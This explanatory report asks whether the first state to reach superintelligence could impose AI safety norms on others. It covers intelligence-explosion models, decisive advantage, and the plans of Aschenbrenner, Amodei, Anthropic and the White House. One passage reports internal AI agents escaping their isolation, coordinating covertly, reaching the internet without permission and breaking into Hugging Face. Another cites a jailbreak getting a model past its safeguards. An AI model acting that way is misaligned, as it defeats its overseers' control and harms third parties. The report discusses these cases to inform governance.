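# Could the first state to reach superintelligence set the safety norms that others follow?

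## What do superintelligence, a decisive lead and safety norms mean?

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. Nobody has built it yet, though several companies are trying. Some writers, AI companies and officials argue that the first state to reach it, or the state with a commanding lead when it arrives, could set the safety rules that others follow. The idea belongs to AI governance, the study of how governments, companies and international bodies can steer the technology. A government that worries about safety has a reason to hurry if the leading state gets to set the rules, but otherwise hurrying may only add to the danger.

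Here, the leader is the state whose developers have the most capable AI, and a follower is any state behind it. A lead is the time, in months or years, that a follower needs to match the leader's current AI.

### Superintelligence and the intelligence explosion

The philosopher Nick Bostrom once defined superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and he counted scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills among the fields. MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ*, a primer from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, adopts this wording and admits that "much" and "practically" are vague. The breadth is the important part. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997 and could do nothing but play chess. AI could also become superhuman at mathematics or hacking long before it does so in general, as Chan, Winter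 and colleagues point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026). The finishing line may therefore be blurry, with one state first in some fields and second in others. (The Trump administration also uses "super intelligence" as its name for all AI, which is a different and much wider sense.)

Most arguments about reaching superintelligence first go back to the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) spells out Good's implicit assumption that the process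 repeats. The first AI builds a second, the second builds a third, and each is better than the last at building AI.

Good wrote that the ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention humanity need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". People who quote him usually leave out this condition, but the filmmaker James Barrat includes it in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*. Barrat also reports that Good, who opened his 1965 paper by claiming that human survival depended on building such a machine early, later changed his mind. In 1998 Good suspected that "survival" should read "extinction", because he thought international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over.

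Chan and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" to mean an AI-driven speed-up of AI progress that compresses years of advances into months or less. Better AI does more research, and does it faster, which has the same effect as hiring more researchers, and this larger workforce then produces still better AI. Chan and colleagues focus on software because a company can use an improved program almost at once, whereas making better chips usually means waiting years for new factories. *Three types of intelligence explosion*, by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, describes other feedback loops. Leading AI companies now employ thousands of expert researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI matches such researchers at roughly today's running costs, a single leading company's computers could run the equivalent of at least millions of them.

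Several factors work against an intelligence explosion. Ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Experiments need computing power, and training needs data. Some tasks may be hard to automate, and others take time, such as training runs that last three months or more. An explosion happens only if the feedback loop is strong enough to overcome all of these.

Whether a small gap in time becomes a large gap in capability depends on the shape of the growth curve. Ord starts from a common model, dA/dt = k·Aʳ, where A is an AI's capability, dA/dt is how fast it grows, k is a constant, and r captures how strongly present capability feeds into further growth. If r = 1, growth is exponential and a follower six months behind trails by a constant ratio. In that case, if the leader's AI is twice as capable as the follower's today, it will still be twice as capable next year. If r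 is below 1, the ratio shrinks, and if r is above 1, it grows even though the follower is still exactly six months behind.

When r = 2, the curve becomes vertical at a definite date. Two years before that date, a leader six months ahead has 1.25 times the follower's capability. The ratio rises to 2 six months before the date and to 7 one month before it. These are worked examples from the equation, not forecasts. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects real AI progress to become vertical; something would flatten the curve first, and on a flat curve the follower catches up. But he also shows that growth can outpace every exponential without ever becoming vertical, and the ratio keeps rising in that case too. He lists this among the dangers of letting AI improve AI, because a rival a few months behind falls further back and a winner-take-all outcome becomes more likely.

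In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) illustrates the same idea with a timetable. One project starts six months ahead of its rival, and each needs a year to get from human-level AI to strong superintelligence. After nine months a project reaches what Bostrom calls the crossover, when the AI begins to contribute more to its own improvement than everyone outside it does. Progress is explosive in the last three months. When the leading project finishes, its rival is still three months short of the crossover. Bostrom compares the projects to cyclists on a hill, where the gap widens as the leader passes the top and speeds down the far side. He chose the durations to illustrate the point, and if getting from human-level AI to strong superintelligence took decades, a six-month lead would hardly matter.

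In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) imagine the twentieth century with technology advancing ten times as fast. The first atomic bomb is dropped three months after the Manhattan Project begins. At that pace, a six-month lead would equal roughly five years of ordinary progress, which could matter a great deal in a military contest. This holds only if the follower stays six months behind, and copying, theft and published research all shorten the lead.

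### A lead, a decisive advantage and a singleton

Bostrom says a project or state has a decisive strategic advantage when its technological and other advantages are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". A sevenfold lead in capability is different, because it does not give a state seven times the power, much less the power to give orders. The advantage needed for world domination is very large, and it changes over time. An entry on the EA Forum (2020) notes that a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today.

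Whether a lead is decisive also depends on what rivals have. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that very advanced AI could be decisive against states with present-day AI but not against states only slightly behind. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the opposite view, held by people who expect the first superintelligence to dominate. They think that once AI automates AI research, any gap can only grow, so even a small lead becomes insurmountable. The two positions differ on how fast AI capability grows and how readily it turns into military force. Someone could accept all of Good's argument and still doubt that AI capability readily turns into military force.

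There is a wide middle ground between having no advantage and having a decisive one. Mateusz, in an essay for the research group Convergence Analysis, describes a state that gains bargaining power, or would probably win a war but with heavy losses, and so cannot easily impose its will. Much of the loose talk about "winning" the AI race seems to fit this middle ground better than Bostrom's definition of a decisive advantage.

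Bostrom also distinguishes having the advantage from being willing to use it. A government might be able to dominate but hold back because it has moral scruples, is unsure of the outcome, or has members who do not trust one another with so much power. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, a blog post by pimpale, combines ability and willingness. Its working definition requires the holder to be able, and plausibly willing, to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology while continuing to develop its own, so a weapon that a government would never fire does not count. This definition is more useful for thinking about safety norms, because "nobody else may build stronger AI" is already a rule, though a crude and one-sided one.

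The holder of such an advantage might use it to create a singleton. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) uses the word for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. That agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and it effectively controls the major features of its domain, including taxation and territory. A world democracy, a world dictatorship or a sufficiently powerful machine would qualify. A moral code that everyone follows because they benefit from doing so might also qualify, and in *Superintelligence* Bostrom adds strong global norms with effective means of enforcement.

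That last case is close to this report's subject. If every state obeyed the same AI rules and the rules were reliably self-enforcing, the world would be partway to a singleton without any world government. It would be only partway because Bostrom's singleton can solve all major global coordination problems, and AI safety is one of many.

A lead is an amount of time, a decisive strategic advantage is a degree of power, and a singleton is a way of organising the world. A state can have a lead without a decisive advantage, and it can have the advantage but choose not to build a singleton. Anyone who argues that the first state to reach superintelligence would be in charge must therefore show both that its lead would give it a decisive advantage and that it would use that advantage to build a singleton. A singleton could also form without any winner, through gradual agreement or a convergence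 of values.

### What counts as a safety norm

In the strict sense, a norm is a shared expectation about proper conduct, which people respect largely because others will think worse of them if they don't. For example, leading AI companies publish "system cards" describing the tests and known risks of major new models, and began doing so before any law required it. A technical standard is a written specification that experts agree on through a standards body. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, specifies how an organisation should manage its AI systems and their risks, but companies are free to ignore it. A law binds everyone in a jurisdiction and carries penalties. The European Union's AI Act of 2024, for example, bans certain kinds of social scoring.

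An international regime is broader than a norm, because it includes both rules that states have accepted and the meetings, secretariats or inspectors that keep those rules working. AI has only limited examples. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, provides for a regular conference of its parties but has no inspectorate.

"Safety norms" here covers all of these, binding or not, as long as they concern how people build, test, secure or use dangerous AI. Such a broad term can mislead. Persuading foreign companies to publish system cards and persuading a rival government to admit inspectors would both count as spreading a norm, but the first is a much smaller achievement.

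Safety norms vary in content as much as in form. The most familiar proposal is that developers test a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it to the public. Chan and colleagues point out that any rule tied to release misses an earlier stage, when companies use their newest systems internally. AI would be automating AI research at that stage, out of public view. They want developers to report on that work to governments and outside auditors.

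Other rules would protect a model's weights, the numbers it acquires in training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without paying to train it. Tight security therefore keeps dangerous AI away from criminals and preserves the leading state's advantage, which gives that state good reason to promote it as a norm.

Limits on automated AI research differ because they restrain the process that widens a lead. Ord mentions limits on how much capability may rise in a month, enforced pauses when AI reaches set levels, and bans on particular approaches to self-improvement. States give up less by accepting bans on certain uses of AI. Mateusz cites the existing agreement between the United States and China to keep AI from controlling nuclear weapons.

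Finally, a rule could require developers to report incidents like one that Chan and colleagues describe. OpenAI was running roughly 1,200 internal AI agents on hacking tests, with each agent supposedly isolated from the others. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without authorisation and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to obtain private information.

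### Four routes to compliance

A rule made by the United States or China does not by itself bind anyone in India. Other states can come to follow a leading state's rules because they are forced to, agree to in a bargain, want access to its market or choose to imitate it.

Britain used force against the Atlantic slave trade. Its navy seized slave ships at sea and in 1850 pursued them into Brazilian ports. Within months, Brazil passed a law that suppressed the trade in earnest. In a bargain, states instead pay others to comply. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricts chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and China and India joined after richer countries agreed in 1990 to help pay for poorer ones to switch to alternatives.

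A state can attach conditions to market access. After the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, the United States passed a law in 1990 requiring double hulls on new tankers calling at its ports. Two years later, the International Maritime Organization added double hulls, or an equivalent design, to its global rules. Norms can also spread by imitation, which requires no leverage. The Australian state of Victoria required people in cars to wear seat belts in 1970, and dozens of countries later passed similar laws.

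These routes require very different amounts of power. To force a rule on a state with nuclear weapons, a leader would need something close to a decisive strategic advantage, because even a badly damaged rival might be able to strike back. A bargain takes less power, though the leader must have something that others want and convince them that it will deliver. Market access depends on having many customers, which a rich state can have without the best AI. Victoria had no power over anybody. In practice the routes mix, and an offer can carry an implied threat when the state making it could also attack.

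"Setting the norms" can mean in a strong sense that the leader decides and other states cannot refuse, or in a weak sense that they adopt the leader's rules because it suits them. They may want money or market access, or find it convenient to use a text that is already drafted. The weak claim is far easier to believe, but a state that adopts a rule for convenience can drop it when it becomes inconvenient. A limit on automated AI research would very quickly become inconvenient for a follower hoping to catch up, so the fact that states copy one another's testing requirements is poor evidence that they would accept such a limit.

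## Who argues that the leader could set the norms, and how does the argument run?

Anyone who thinks a leader could get its rivals to limit their AI research has to explain why those rivals would comply. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the bluntest explanation in his June 2024 essay series, *Situational Awareness*. He wrote that the United States must lead and must "use that lead to enforce safety norms on the rest of the world". The AI company Anthropic, its chief executive and the American government have offered gentler versions.

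### Win first, then offer terms

Aschenbrenner starts from military power. He expects superintelligence to amount to billions of automated scientists, who could do decades of weapons research in a few years. A lead of one to three years might then make a war as lopsided as the American-led coalition's war against Iraq in 1991. He thinks a lead of a few months might suffice if the intelligence explosion is fast enough.

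A government that is well ahead can also use part of its lead to make AI safer. It can slow down at a dangerous moment, and Aschenbrenner gives the example of a six-month delay in the middle of the intelligence explosion. It could also move much of its compute (the chips and computing power that AI needs) to alignment research, which tries to make AI do what its developers intend. If the United States had a two-year lead, Aschenbrenner's example of a healthy one, it would still be eighteen months ahead after a six-month delay. With a lead of two months, the same delay could put it four months behind, and Aschenbrenner expects that it would not slow down at all.

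Aschenbrenner has little hope for a treaty while the race is close, because either side could break out, leaving the agreement openly or in secret and racing ahead before others can respond. He compares this with nuclear arms control in the 1980s. The United States and the Soviet Union each had thousands of warheads, so neither could gain much by secretly building more. A world with no warheads would be far less stable, since the first state to cheat would have the only ones. Aschenbrenner thinks AI is more like the world with no warheads, because if a lead of a few months is decisive, a few months of secret work could be enough to win.

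Aschenbrenner would therefore have the United States wait until it is clearly going to win before offering China and other adversaries a deal. It would promise not to interfere in their affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, they would accept safety norms and controls on the spread of dangerous technology. They would agree because they knew they could not win, and the offer might also dissuade them from a last attempt at sabotage. Aschenbrenner's model is nuclear non-proliferation, in which the United States offered help with civilian nuclear technology and kept its military power in reserve.

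Of the four routes to compliance, this plan combines a bargain with force and doesn't use market access or imitation. China would get something in return, but "enforce" is the right word because a state that has already lost can't hold out for better terms. Beyond non-proliferation, Aschenbrenner writes only of "safety norms", without specifying which tests or limits he means or whether American developers would have to accept them too.

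The plan also requires the race to end and everyone to know that it has. Aschenbrenner rejects an early treaty because a state that cheated could still pull ahead, and the same objection applies to a later treaty for as long as that remains possible. Rivals would have every reason to keep racing until the race ended, and afterwards they would have to trust a promise from a state that no longer needed anything from them.

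### A coalition that others want to join

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed something more gradual in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay. A coalition of democracies, which he called an "entente", would get ahead in AI by securing its own supply of chips and obstructing its adversaries'. It would then combine military superiority with an offer to share the benefits of AI, drawing in more countries until the holdouts were better off joining. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes Amodei's hope that democracies could turn their superiority into a "durable advantage" and perhaps an "eternal 1991". The Soviet Union's collapse that year left the democracies with the upper hand. The physicist Max Tegmark, who opposes the strategy, reported that the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, also uses the name "entente" and that the strategy was gaining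 ground in American and allied circles.

Amodei described the coalition more fully in June 2026, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Its members would share chips and chipmaking equipment freely with each other and deny them to adversaries. They would coordinate their safety rules, defend one another against hostile uses of AI, and align their drug approval systems so that AI-designed medicines reached patients sooner. Each state would keep full authority over its own affairs. The coalition would start with like-minded democracies and admit other states willing to meet its standards. Ideally, Amodei would like the whole world to join.

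Amodei's coalition combines a bargain with market access, because members would get chips, medicines and protection that outsiders would not. The threat of force is implicit. Amodei compares a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War, and he wants the coalition to be able to "contain and outcompete" repressive regimes outside it.

The coalition could start work long before anyone had won. Its norms are also more detailed than Aschenbrenner's. Amodei wants the coalition to coordinate, across countries, the rules he recommends for the United States. Outside experts would test the largest models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a model that posed unacceptable risks. Developers would have to protect their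 model weights and report serious incidents promptly.

But members would also have to renounce AI-powered repression. Anthropic accuses the Chinese government of already practising it, so Beijing would have to give up far more than Canada to join. The coalition might do a lot of good without China, but its rules would then not bind the leader's main rival.

### Anthropic's two scenarios

Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) describes two scenarios for 2028. In the first, the American government has cracked down on chip smuggling, on Chinese firms' use of foreign data centres, and on distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs to reproduce its abilities. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, which Anthropic thinks would give democracies "critical breathing room" to set the rules and norms. In the second, Washington has failed to act and Chinese models are only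 a few months behind. Cheap Chinese AI has spread through much of the Global South, and authoritarian governments shape the norms.

The 12 to 24 months is a target. When Anthropic published the paper, it put the actual American lead at "at least several months".

Anthropic argues that when rivals are close, companies feel pressure to release models without careful testing, and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. A longer lead would ease both problems. It would also make the United States a more attractive partner, and a larger coalition would have more say over global norms and buy more American AI, which would strengthen the lead. Finally, Washington would gain leverage over Beijing in talks about AI governance and trade.

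Anthropic supports AI safety discussions with Chinese experts and argues that these discussions are most likely to succeed when the United States is far ahead. It gives no example of a large lead having this effect. A large lead could plausibly make success less likely, because a government that is far behind may suspect that safety rules are meant to keep it there.

Part of the paper's case for democratic leadership is that Chinese labs have been less careful. By 2025, only three of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluations. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an American government body, tested DeepSeek's R1-0528 model with a common jailbreak, a trick for getting past a model's safeguards. The model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American comparison models. This evidence is about companies, so it doesn't show whether the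 American government would turn its companies' better habits into rules for everybody.

Anthropic disagrees with Aschenbrenner about whether the competition has an end. It writes that calling it a race "can give the false impression that there is a finish line". It expects a continuing contest over who has the best models, who uses AI most effectively at home, whose AI the rest of the world runs on, and who stays politically stable through the economic upheaval. Anthropic used to sound more confident that a lead would last. In an earlier pitch deck, quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, it predicted that the companies training the best models of 2025/26 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up".

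If the race has no clear end, the time for Aschenbrenner's bargain never comes. China would never know it had lost, so it might accept a rule one year and drop it when the gap narrowed. The United States would have to maintain its lead to keep its norms in force. Anthropic's version, however, requires only enough of a lead to provide some leverage, not a decisive strategic advantage.

The second scenario also weakens the link between having the best AI and setting the norms. American models are still slightly better, but China gains influence because its AI is cheap and customers can run it on their own premises. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, his written testimony to the US Senate, Anthropic's head of national security Tarun Chhabra (2025) made two similar claims, which could apply to different countries. He wrote that the country that leads in AI will shape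 the global order of this century, and that the country whose AI infrastructure is most widely adopted will have enormous influence over AI's development and values.

Anthropic also has a commercial interest here. Its models compete with Chinese ones, and the policies it recommends would hold those competitors back.

### What governments claim

The White House made a similar-sounding claim in *America's AI Action Plan* (2025): "Whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards". An ecosystem includes chips, data centres, software and customers, so the state with the largest one need not have the most capable model. The plan accordingly urges the United States to get other countries to adopt American systems, hardware and standards. In the same month as the plan, Trump ordered support for "full-stack" exports, which bundle hardware, data systems, models, security and applications.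 According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes the Export of American AI Technologies* (2025), the government can back the packages it selects with loans, guarantees and technical help.

A country that buys the whole bundle is likely to get American standards with it. This is closest to the market-access route, although the leverage comes from what the United States sells, whereas with oil tankers it comes from access to American ports. The American standards may have little to do with safety.

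The plan compares the AI race with the space race, which the United States won. That precedent fits poorly with the idea that the winner sets the rules, because the United States negotiated the Outer Space Treaty with the Soviet Union while the race was still going on. The treaty, which bans nuclear weapons in orbit, opened for signature in 1967, two years before the first Moon landing.

In September 2026, Trump said that "whoever wins AI wins" and suggested that winning would help to address the risks, according to ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026), which doesn't explain how. Two weeks later, just after a summit with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, reporters asked him about AI again. He said, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other" (*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026). Anthropic also wants the United States to stay ahead,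 but it sees a large lead as the best position from which to engage with China, whereas Trump sees it as a reason not to cooperate. Even so, the two governments agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

It is also unclear which norms Washington would want to spread. Fortune (2026) reports that in May 2026 Trump called off signing an executive order on advanced AI because he did not want to "get in the way of that lead". He later signed a version that relies on voluntary cooperation from AI companies. In late September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement that calls for outside evaluators and independent board oversight. Trump called it "morally binding", and Basu (2026), in *Trump's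 AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes it as formal self-regulation. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require AI developers to be more open about safety. But if Washington asked Beijing to put binding limits on Chinese labs, it would be asking for more than it had demanded of American labs.

Chinese leaders have talked about AI leadership differently. At a Politburo meeting in April 2025, Xi called on China to "face up to the gap" and "firmly seize the initiative in AI", in a translation that Chhabra quotes. There he was talking about catching up, and he did not claim that the winner could dictate rules to everyone else. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) write in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. By contrast, they note, a US congressional commission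 recommended in 2024 that the government set up a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence, AI that can match highly competent people at most cognitive tasks.

A state does not need the best AI to found an organisation and invite others to join, and China is trying to shape the rules this way. *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026), an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, reports that 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai in July 2026 to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, with its headquarters in China. The United States was not among them.

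### The argument in six steps

The strongest version of the argument, which is close to Aschenbrenner's, has six steps.

1. One state reaches superintelligence first, or has a commanding lead as it arrives.
2. The lead gives that state decisive power over others.
3. The lead lasts long enough for the state to use it.
4. Rivals neither stop the leader beforehand nor refuse its terms afterwards.
5. The leader controls its own AI and chooses good norms.
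6. Other states comply, and the leader can check that they do.

People reject the argument at different points. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* surveys what AI experts and company leaders have said in public and sorts their views into three doctrines. Believers in the "dominance doctrine" expect AI to advance fast enough to make a lead decisive, and assume the leader could keep its AI under control. Those who hold the "extinction doctrine" also expect AI to advance very fast, but they think people will lose control of it, so the leader could not set norms. Those who hold the "replacement doctrine" expect AI to take over much human work without enabling one country's military to prevail over all the rest, so the lead never becomes decisive. The boundaries are blurry, and many experts hedge between doctrines.

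According to the survey, people who hope that democracies will win and then press others diplomatically to accept limits generally argue that their side must try to win, without confidently predicting that it will. A government could accept this argument even if it thought the six steps were unlikely to succeed.

Rendall and colleagues object to the race itself because the United States might lose it, the race might start a war, and the winner might lose control of the AI. These are failures of the first, fourth and fifth steps, and in each case trying to set norms by taking the lead could leave the world worse off than not trying.

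If each of the six steps has an 80% chance of holding, the chance that all six hold is 0.8⁶, or about 26%. At 90% each, it is about 53%. These figures are only illustrations, since nobody has measured the actual chances.

This kind of arithmetic can mislead, because almost any prediction looks unlikely once it is split into enough steps. Multiplying is also correct only if the steps are independent, or if each figure already assumes that the earlier steps have held. Otherwise, six estimates of 80% are compatible with any overall chance from zero to 80%. The chance is 80% if the steps all succeed or fail together, and zero if every possible future includes at least one failed step.

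The steps are not independent, because several depend on the speed of the intelligence explosion. Suppose a fast explosion and a slow one are equally likely. If it is fast, the lead is certain to become decisive and to last long enough. If it is slow, each of these has an independent 60% chance. Each is then 80% likely overall, but the chance of both is 68%, slightly more than the 64% we would get by multiplying the overall probabilities.

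Speed also makes AI harder to control, because it leaves less time for testing. Suppose the leader has a 60% chance of controlling its AI if the explosion is fast and is certain to control it if the explosion is slow. Its overall chance of control is again 80%. But the leader gets both decisive power and control only 60% of the time, which is less than the 64% found by multiplying the two 80% chances.

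The more decisive a lead looks, the more reason rivals have to sabotage the leader's data centres or attack before it is too late, a danger that Aschenbrenner himself raises. Six months of extra safety work might make the leader more likely to control its AI, but would leave it with a shorter lead when it came to set terms for others.

Weaker versions of the argument have fewer steps. The table compares what four versions require: Aschenbrenner's plan to win and then offer terms, Amodei's coalition, Anthropic's lead of 12 to 24 months, and the White House's claim about the largest ecosystem.

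| What has to happen | Win, then offer terms | Growing coalition | 12 to 24 month lead | Largest ecosystem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One side gets far ahead in AI capability | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| The lead gives it decisive power | Yes | No, though it would help | No | No |
| The lead lasts | Until rivals accept terms | While members want what the coalition supplies | For as long as the norms are to hold | While customers keep buying |
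| Rivals give way | Yes | Only if they are to join | Only on rules meant to bind them | No |
| The leader controls its AI and picks good norms | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Others comply and the leader can check | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If only the last two steps were necessary, the chance of success would be 64% on the same illustrative figures. A leader that failed to impose its terms on rivals could still persuade its customers, so on these figures its chance of having some influence over safety norms is higher than 26%. But a coalition of democracies could require tests of every model sold within its borders, including Chinese ones, and still have no say over what a Chinese lab builds for its own government.

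## Would reaching superintelligence first give a state decisive power?

The United States would need power over China itself to limit what a Chinese lab builds for its own government. Aschenbrenner and others expect superintelligence to provide that power in four steps. First, AI would take over AI research and rapidly improve. The improved AI would then speed up science and weapons development, robots would mass-produce what it designs, and the resulting military and economy would outclass everyone else's. The early steps would happen mostly inside data centres, but the later ones would need mines, factories, test ranges and trained soldiers. Much of the disagreement is about how fast those later steps could happen.

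### From automated research to robot armies

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner illustrates the pace he expects by imagining the twentieth century's military progress happening in less than a decade. Armies would go from horses and rifles to tanks in about two years. They would get supersonic fighters, nuclear weapons and intercontinental missiles about two years later, and stealth aircraft and precision bombs two years after that.

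All this would still have to be built. Aschenbrenner expects AI to solve robotics and automate physical labour, so that robot factories multiply rapidly. Economic growth might then reach tens of percent a year. If two economies start out the same size and one grows at 30% a year while the other grows at 3%, the first will be about ten times as large after ten years. Aschenbrenner imagines such an economy producing millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones.

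A superintelligence might also give a state a military advantage without new factories. Aschenbrenner thinks the first ones might be able to shut down an older military by hacking it, even before they were widely used. AI could also improve intelligence analysis and war planning, which need few new factories. In *AI and International Security*, which draws on interviews with senior national security leaders, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) expect AI to affect how well states understand and adapt to a changing strategic situation, as well as their military force and the resources behind it.

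### How much is a six-month lead worth?

In MacAskill and Moorhouse's example, research runs at ten times its normal speed, so a six-month lead is worth five years of ordinary progress. The same lead would be worth one year at twice the normal speed and fifteen years at thirty times. The table multiplies shorter and longer leads by the speed of research.

| Speed of research | Two-month lead | Six-month lead | Two-year lead |
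|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times normal | 4 months | 1 year | 4 years |
| 10 times normal | 1 year 8 months | 5 years | 20 years |
| 30 times normal | 5 years | 15 years | 60 years |

These figures assume that the follower goes through the same acceleration later, so the advantage is temporary. If progress slowed from ten times the normal speed to twice, a six-month lead would soon equal one year of normal progress again instead of five. A leader would have to use its advantage while research was still fast.

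The table also covers the case where AI speeds up only research. Suppose that a new weapon takes ten years to develop and introduce, with five years spent on design and five on testing, manufacturing and training. If AI makes the design work ten times faster, the whole programme takes five and a half years. Making the design work thirty times faster saves only about another four months.

Thomas Kwa, of the AI evaluation organisation METR, applies the same reasoning to software. If the rest of the job is a strict bottleneck, faster coding can raise output only up to a limit. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's modelling. The case for decisive power depends on AI speeding up testing and manufacturing as well, which it might do through simulation and robots.

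### The Gulf War comparison

Aschenbrenner's main evidence that a technological lead can be decisive is the 1991 war over Kuwait, in which he puts the American-led coalition 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and had had plenty of time to dig in. Attackers normally want three to five times as many troops as an entrenched defender, but the coalition had no real advantage in numbers.

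The ground war in the 1991 Gulf War lasted 100 hours. Aschenbrenner gives the coalition's dead as 292 and Iraq's as 20,000 to 50,000. The coalition lost 31 tanks and Iraq lost more than 3,000. He attributes the difference to guided weapons, early stealth aircraft, better sensors, and tank sights that worked at night and in dust storms. Iraqi engineers could have understood all of this technology, so a state with a technological lead might not need weapons beyond its rival's understanding to win.

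If research runs at ten times its normal speed, a two-year lead is worth twenty years of normal research. An eight-month lead is worth as much at thirty times the normal speed, and a six-month lead at forty times. Aschenbrenner's estimate that a lead of one to three years would be decisive fits a speed-up of about ten or twenty times, provided the army gets new weapons as fast as researchers can invent them.

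That is a demanding condition. The coalition led in weapons it already owned in quantity and had trained its soldiers to use, such as the American M1 tank, which had entered service in 1980. It had also bombed Iraqi forces for more than five weeks before the ground attack. A state with designs twenty years ahead of its rival's but the same tanks would have fought a very different war.

The coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait but left Saddam Hussein in power. The ceasefire terms required Iraq to give up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes and admit United Nations inspectors. The inspectors destroyed a great deal, but Iraq obstructed them for years, and they left in 1998. One of the most lopsided wars in modern history therefore secured only about seven years of grudging compliance, even though Iraq had no nuclear weapons.

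### Could superintelligence defeat a nuclear deterrent?

Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would probably be decisive even against China and Russia, which have nuclear weapons. Better sensors could find the quietest submarines and the trucks that carry mobile missiles. Millions or billions of mouse-sized drones could cross the border unseen and sabotage nuclear forces. Robot factories could make thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile.

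To show how good missile defence already is, Aschenbrenner cites Iran's attack on Israel, in which Israel and its allies intercepted 99% of about 300 missiles. That rate is very good against conventional explosives, but the three or so missiles that got through could have destroyed three cities if they had carried nuclear warheads.

The political scientist James Fearon takes the opposite view in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a RAND volume by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues. His argument starts with nuclear weapons, which let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. A nuclear-armed state that is losing on the battlefield can still do terrible damage, so invading it is extremely dangerous however good the invader's army is.

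Fearon's example is North Korea, which has 7% of America's population, a tiny economy and thousands fewer warheads. Before nuclear weapons, a country like that would have been nearly helpless against a great power unless another great power protected it. Yet the United States can't safely invade North Korea and has failed to coerce it into ending its weapons programme. Since a huge economic and military advantage hasn't given the United States control over North Korea, even a larger one might not give it control over China.

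To escape this situation, the leading state would need either a first strike that destroys all of its rival's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence against them. A first strike must find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried weapons at about the same time. Fearon points out that this involves thousands of uncertain steps and that nobody can rehearse it under real conditions.

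An attacker would need near-perfect reliability to destroy all of a rival's launchers. If the rival has 200 separate launchers and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others, the chance of destroying all 200 is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. At 99.9% each, the chance rises to about 82%, which still leaves almost a one-in-five risk that at least one survives. Without a realistic test, the attacker could hardly know whether its success rate was 99% or 99.9%. A single hidden flaw could also make many of the attacks fail together.

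A defender can make its nuclear deterrent harder to defeat. Fearon suggests decoys, more mobile launchers, and keeping command systems off outside networks so that hackers can't reach them. If AI made the oceans transparent, states could keep their missile submarines in large lakes, out of reach of the ships and aircraft that hunt them. If AI made missile defence nearly perfect, a state could smuggle small bombs into its enemy's cities or hide them on the seabed. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo that missile defences can't stop, apparently in part because of American missile defence.

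Fearon means all this to apply to superintelligence as well as weaker AI. He argues that intelligence can't make up for missing information. For example, if a general picks an attack route by tossing a coin in private, nobody can predict the route before the order goes out. He admits he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail the people who control the weapons, though he considers mind control on the necessary scale unlikely.

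The dispute is largely about whether a follower could build Fearon's countermeasures, most of which don't exist yet, before the leader was ready to strike. *An AI capabilities gap can endanger nuclear deterrence*, from the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank, argues that the follower might be too slow. FAI expects that AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware to a tenth by the mid-2030s. The leader could then build what it needed for a first strike quickly and cheaply, and a state with weaker AI would struggle to keep up.

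This is a serious reply, because manufacturing delays hold back both sides. But the leader must stop practically every warhead, while the follower only has to get a few through. The follower can also start early, with trucks, tunnels and decoys that need no advanced AI. Fearon has the stronger argument if the follower's arsenal is large and well hidden and the leader is months ahead. There is much less reason for confidence if the arsenal is small or the gap equals several decades of progress.

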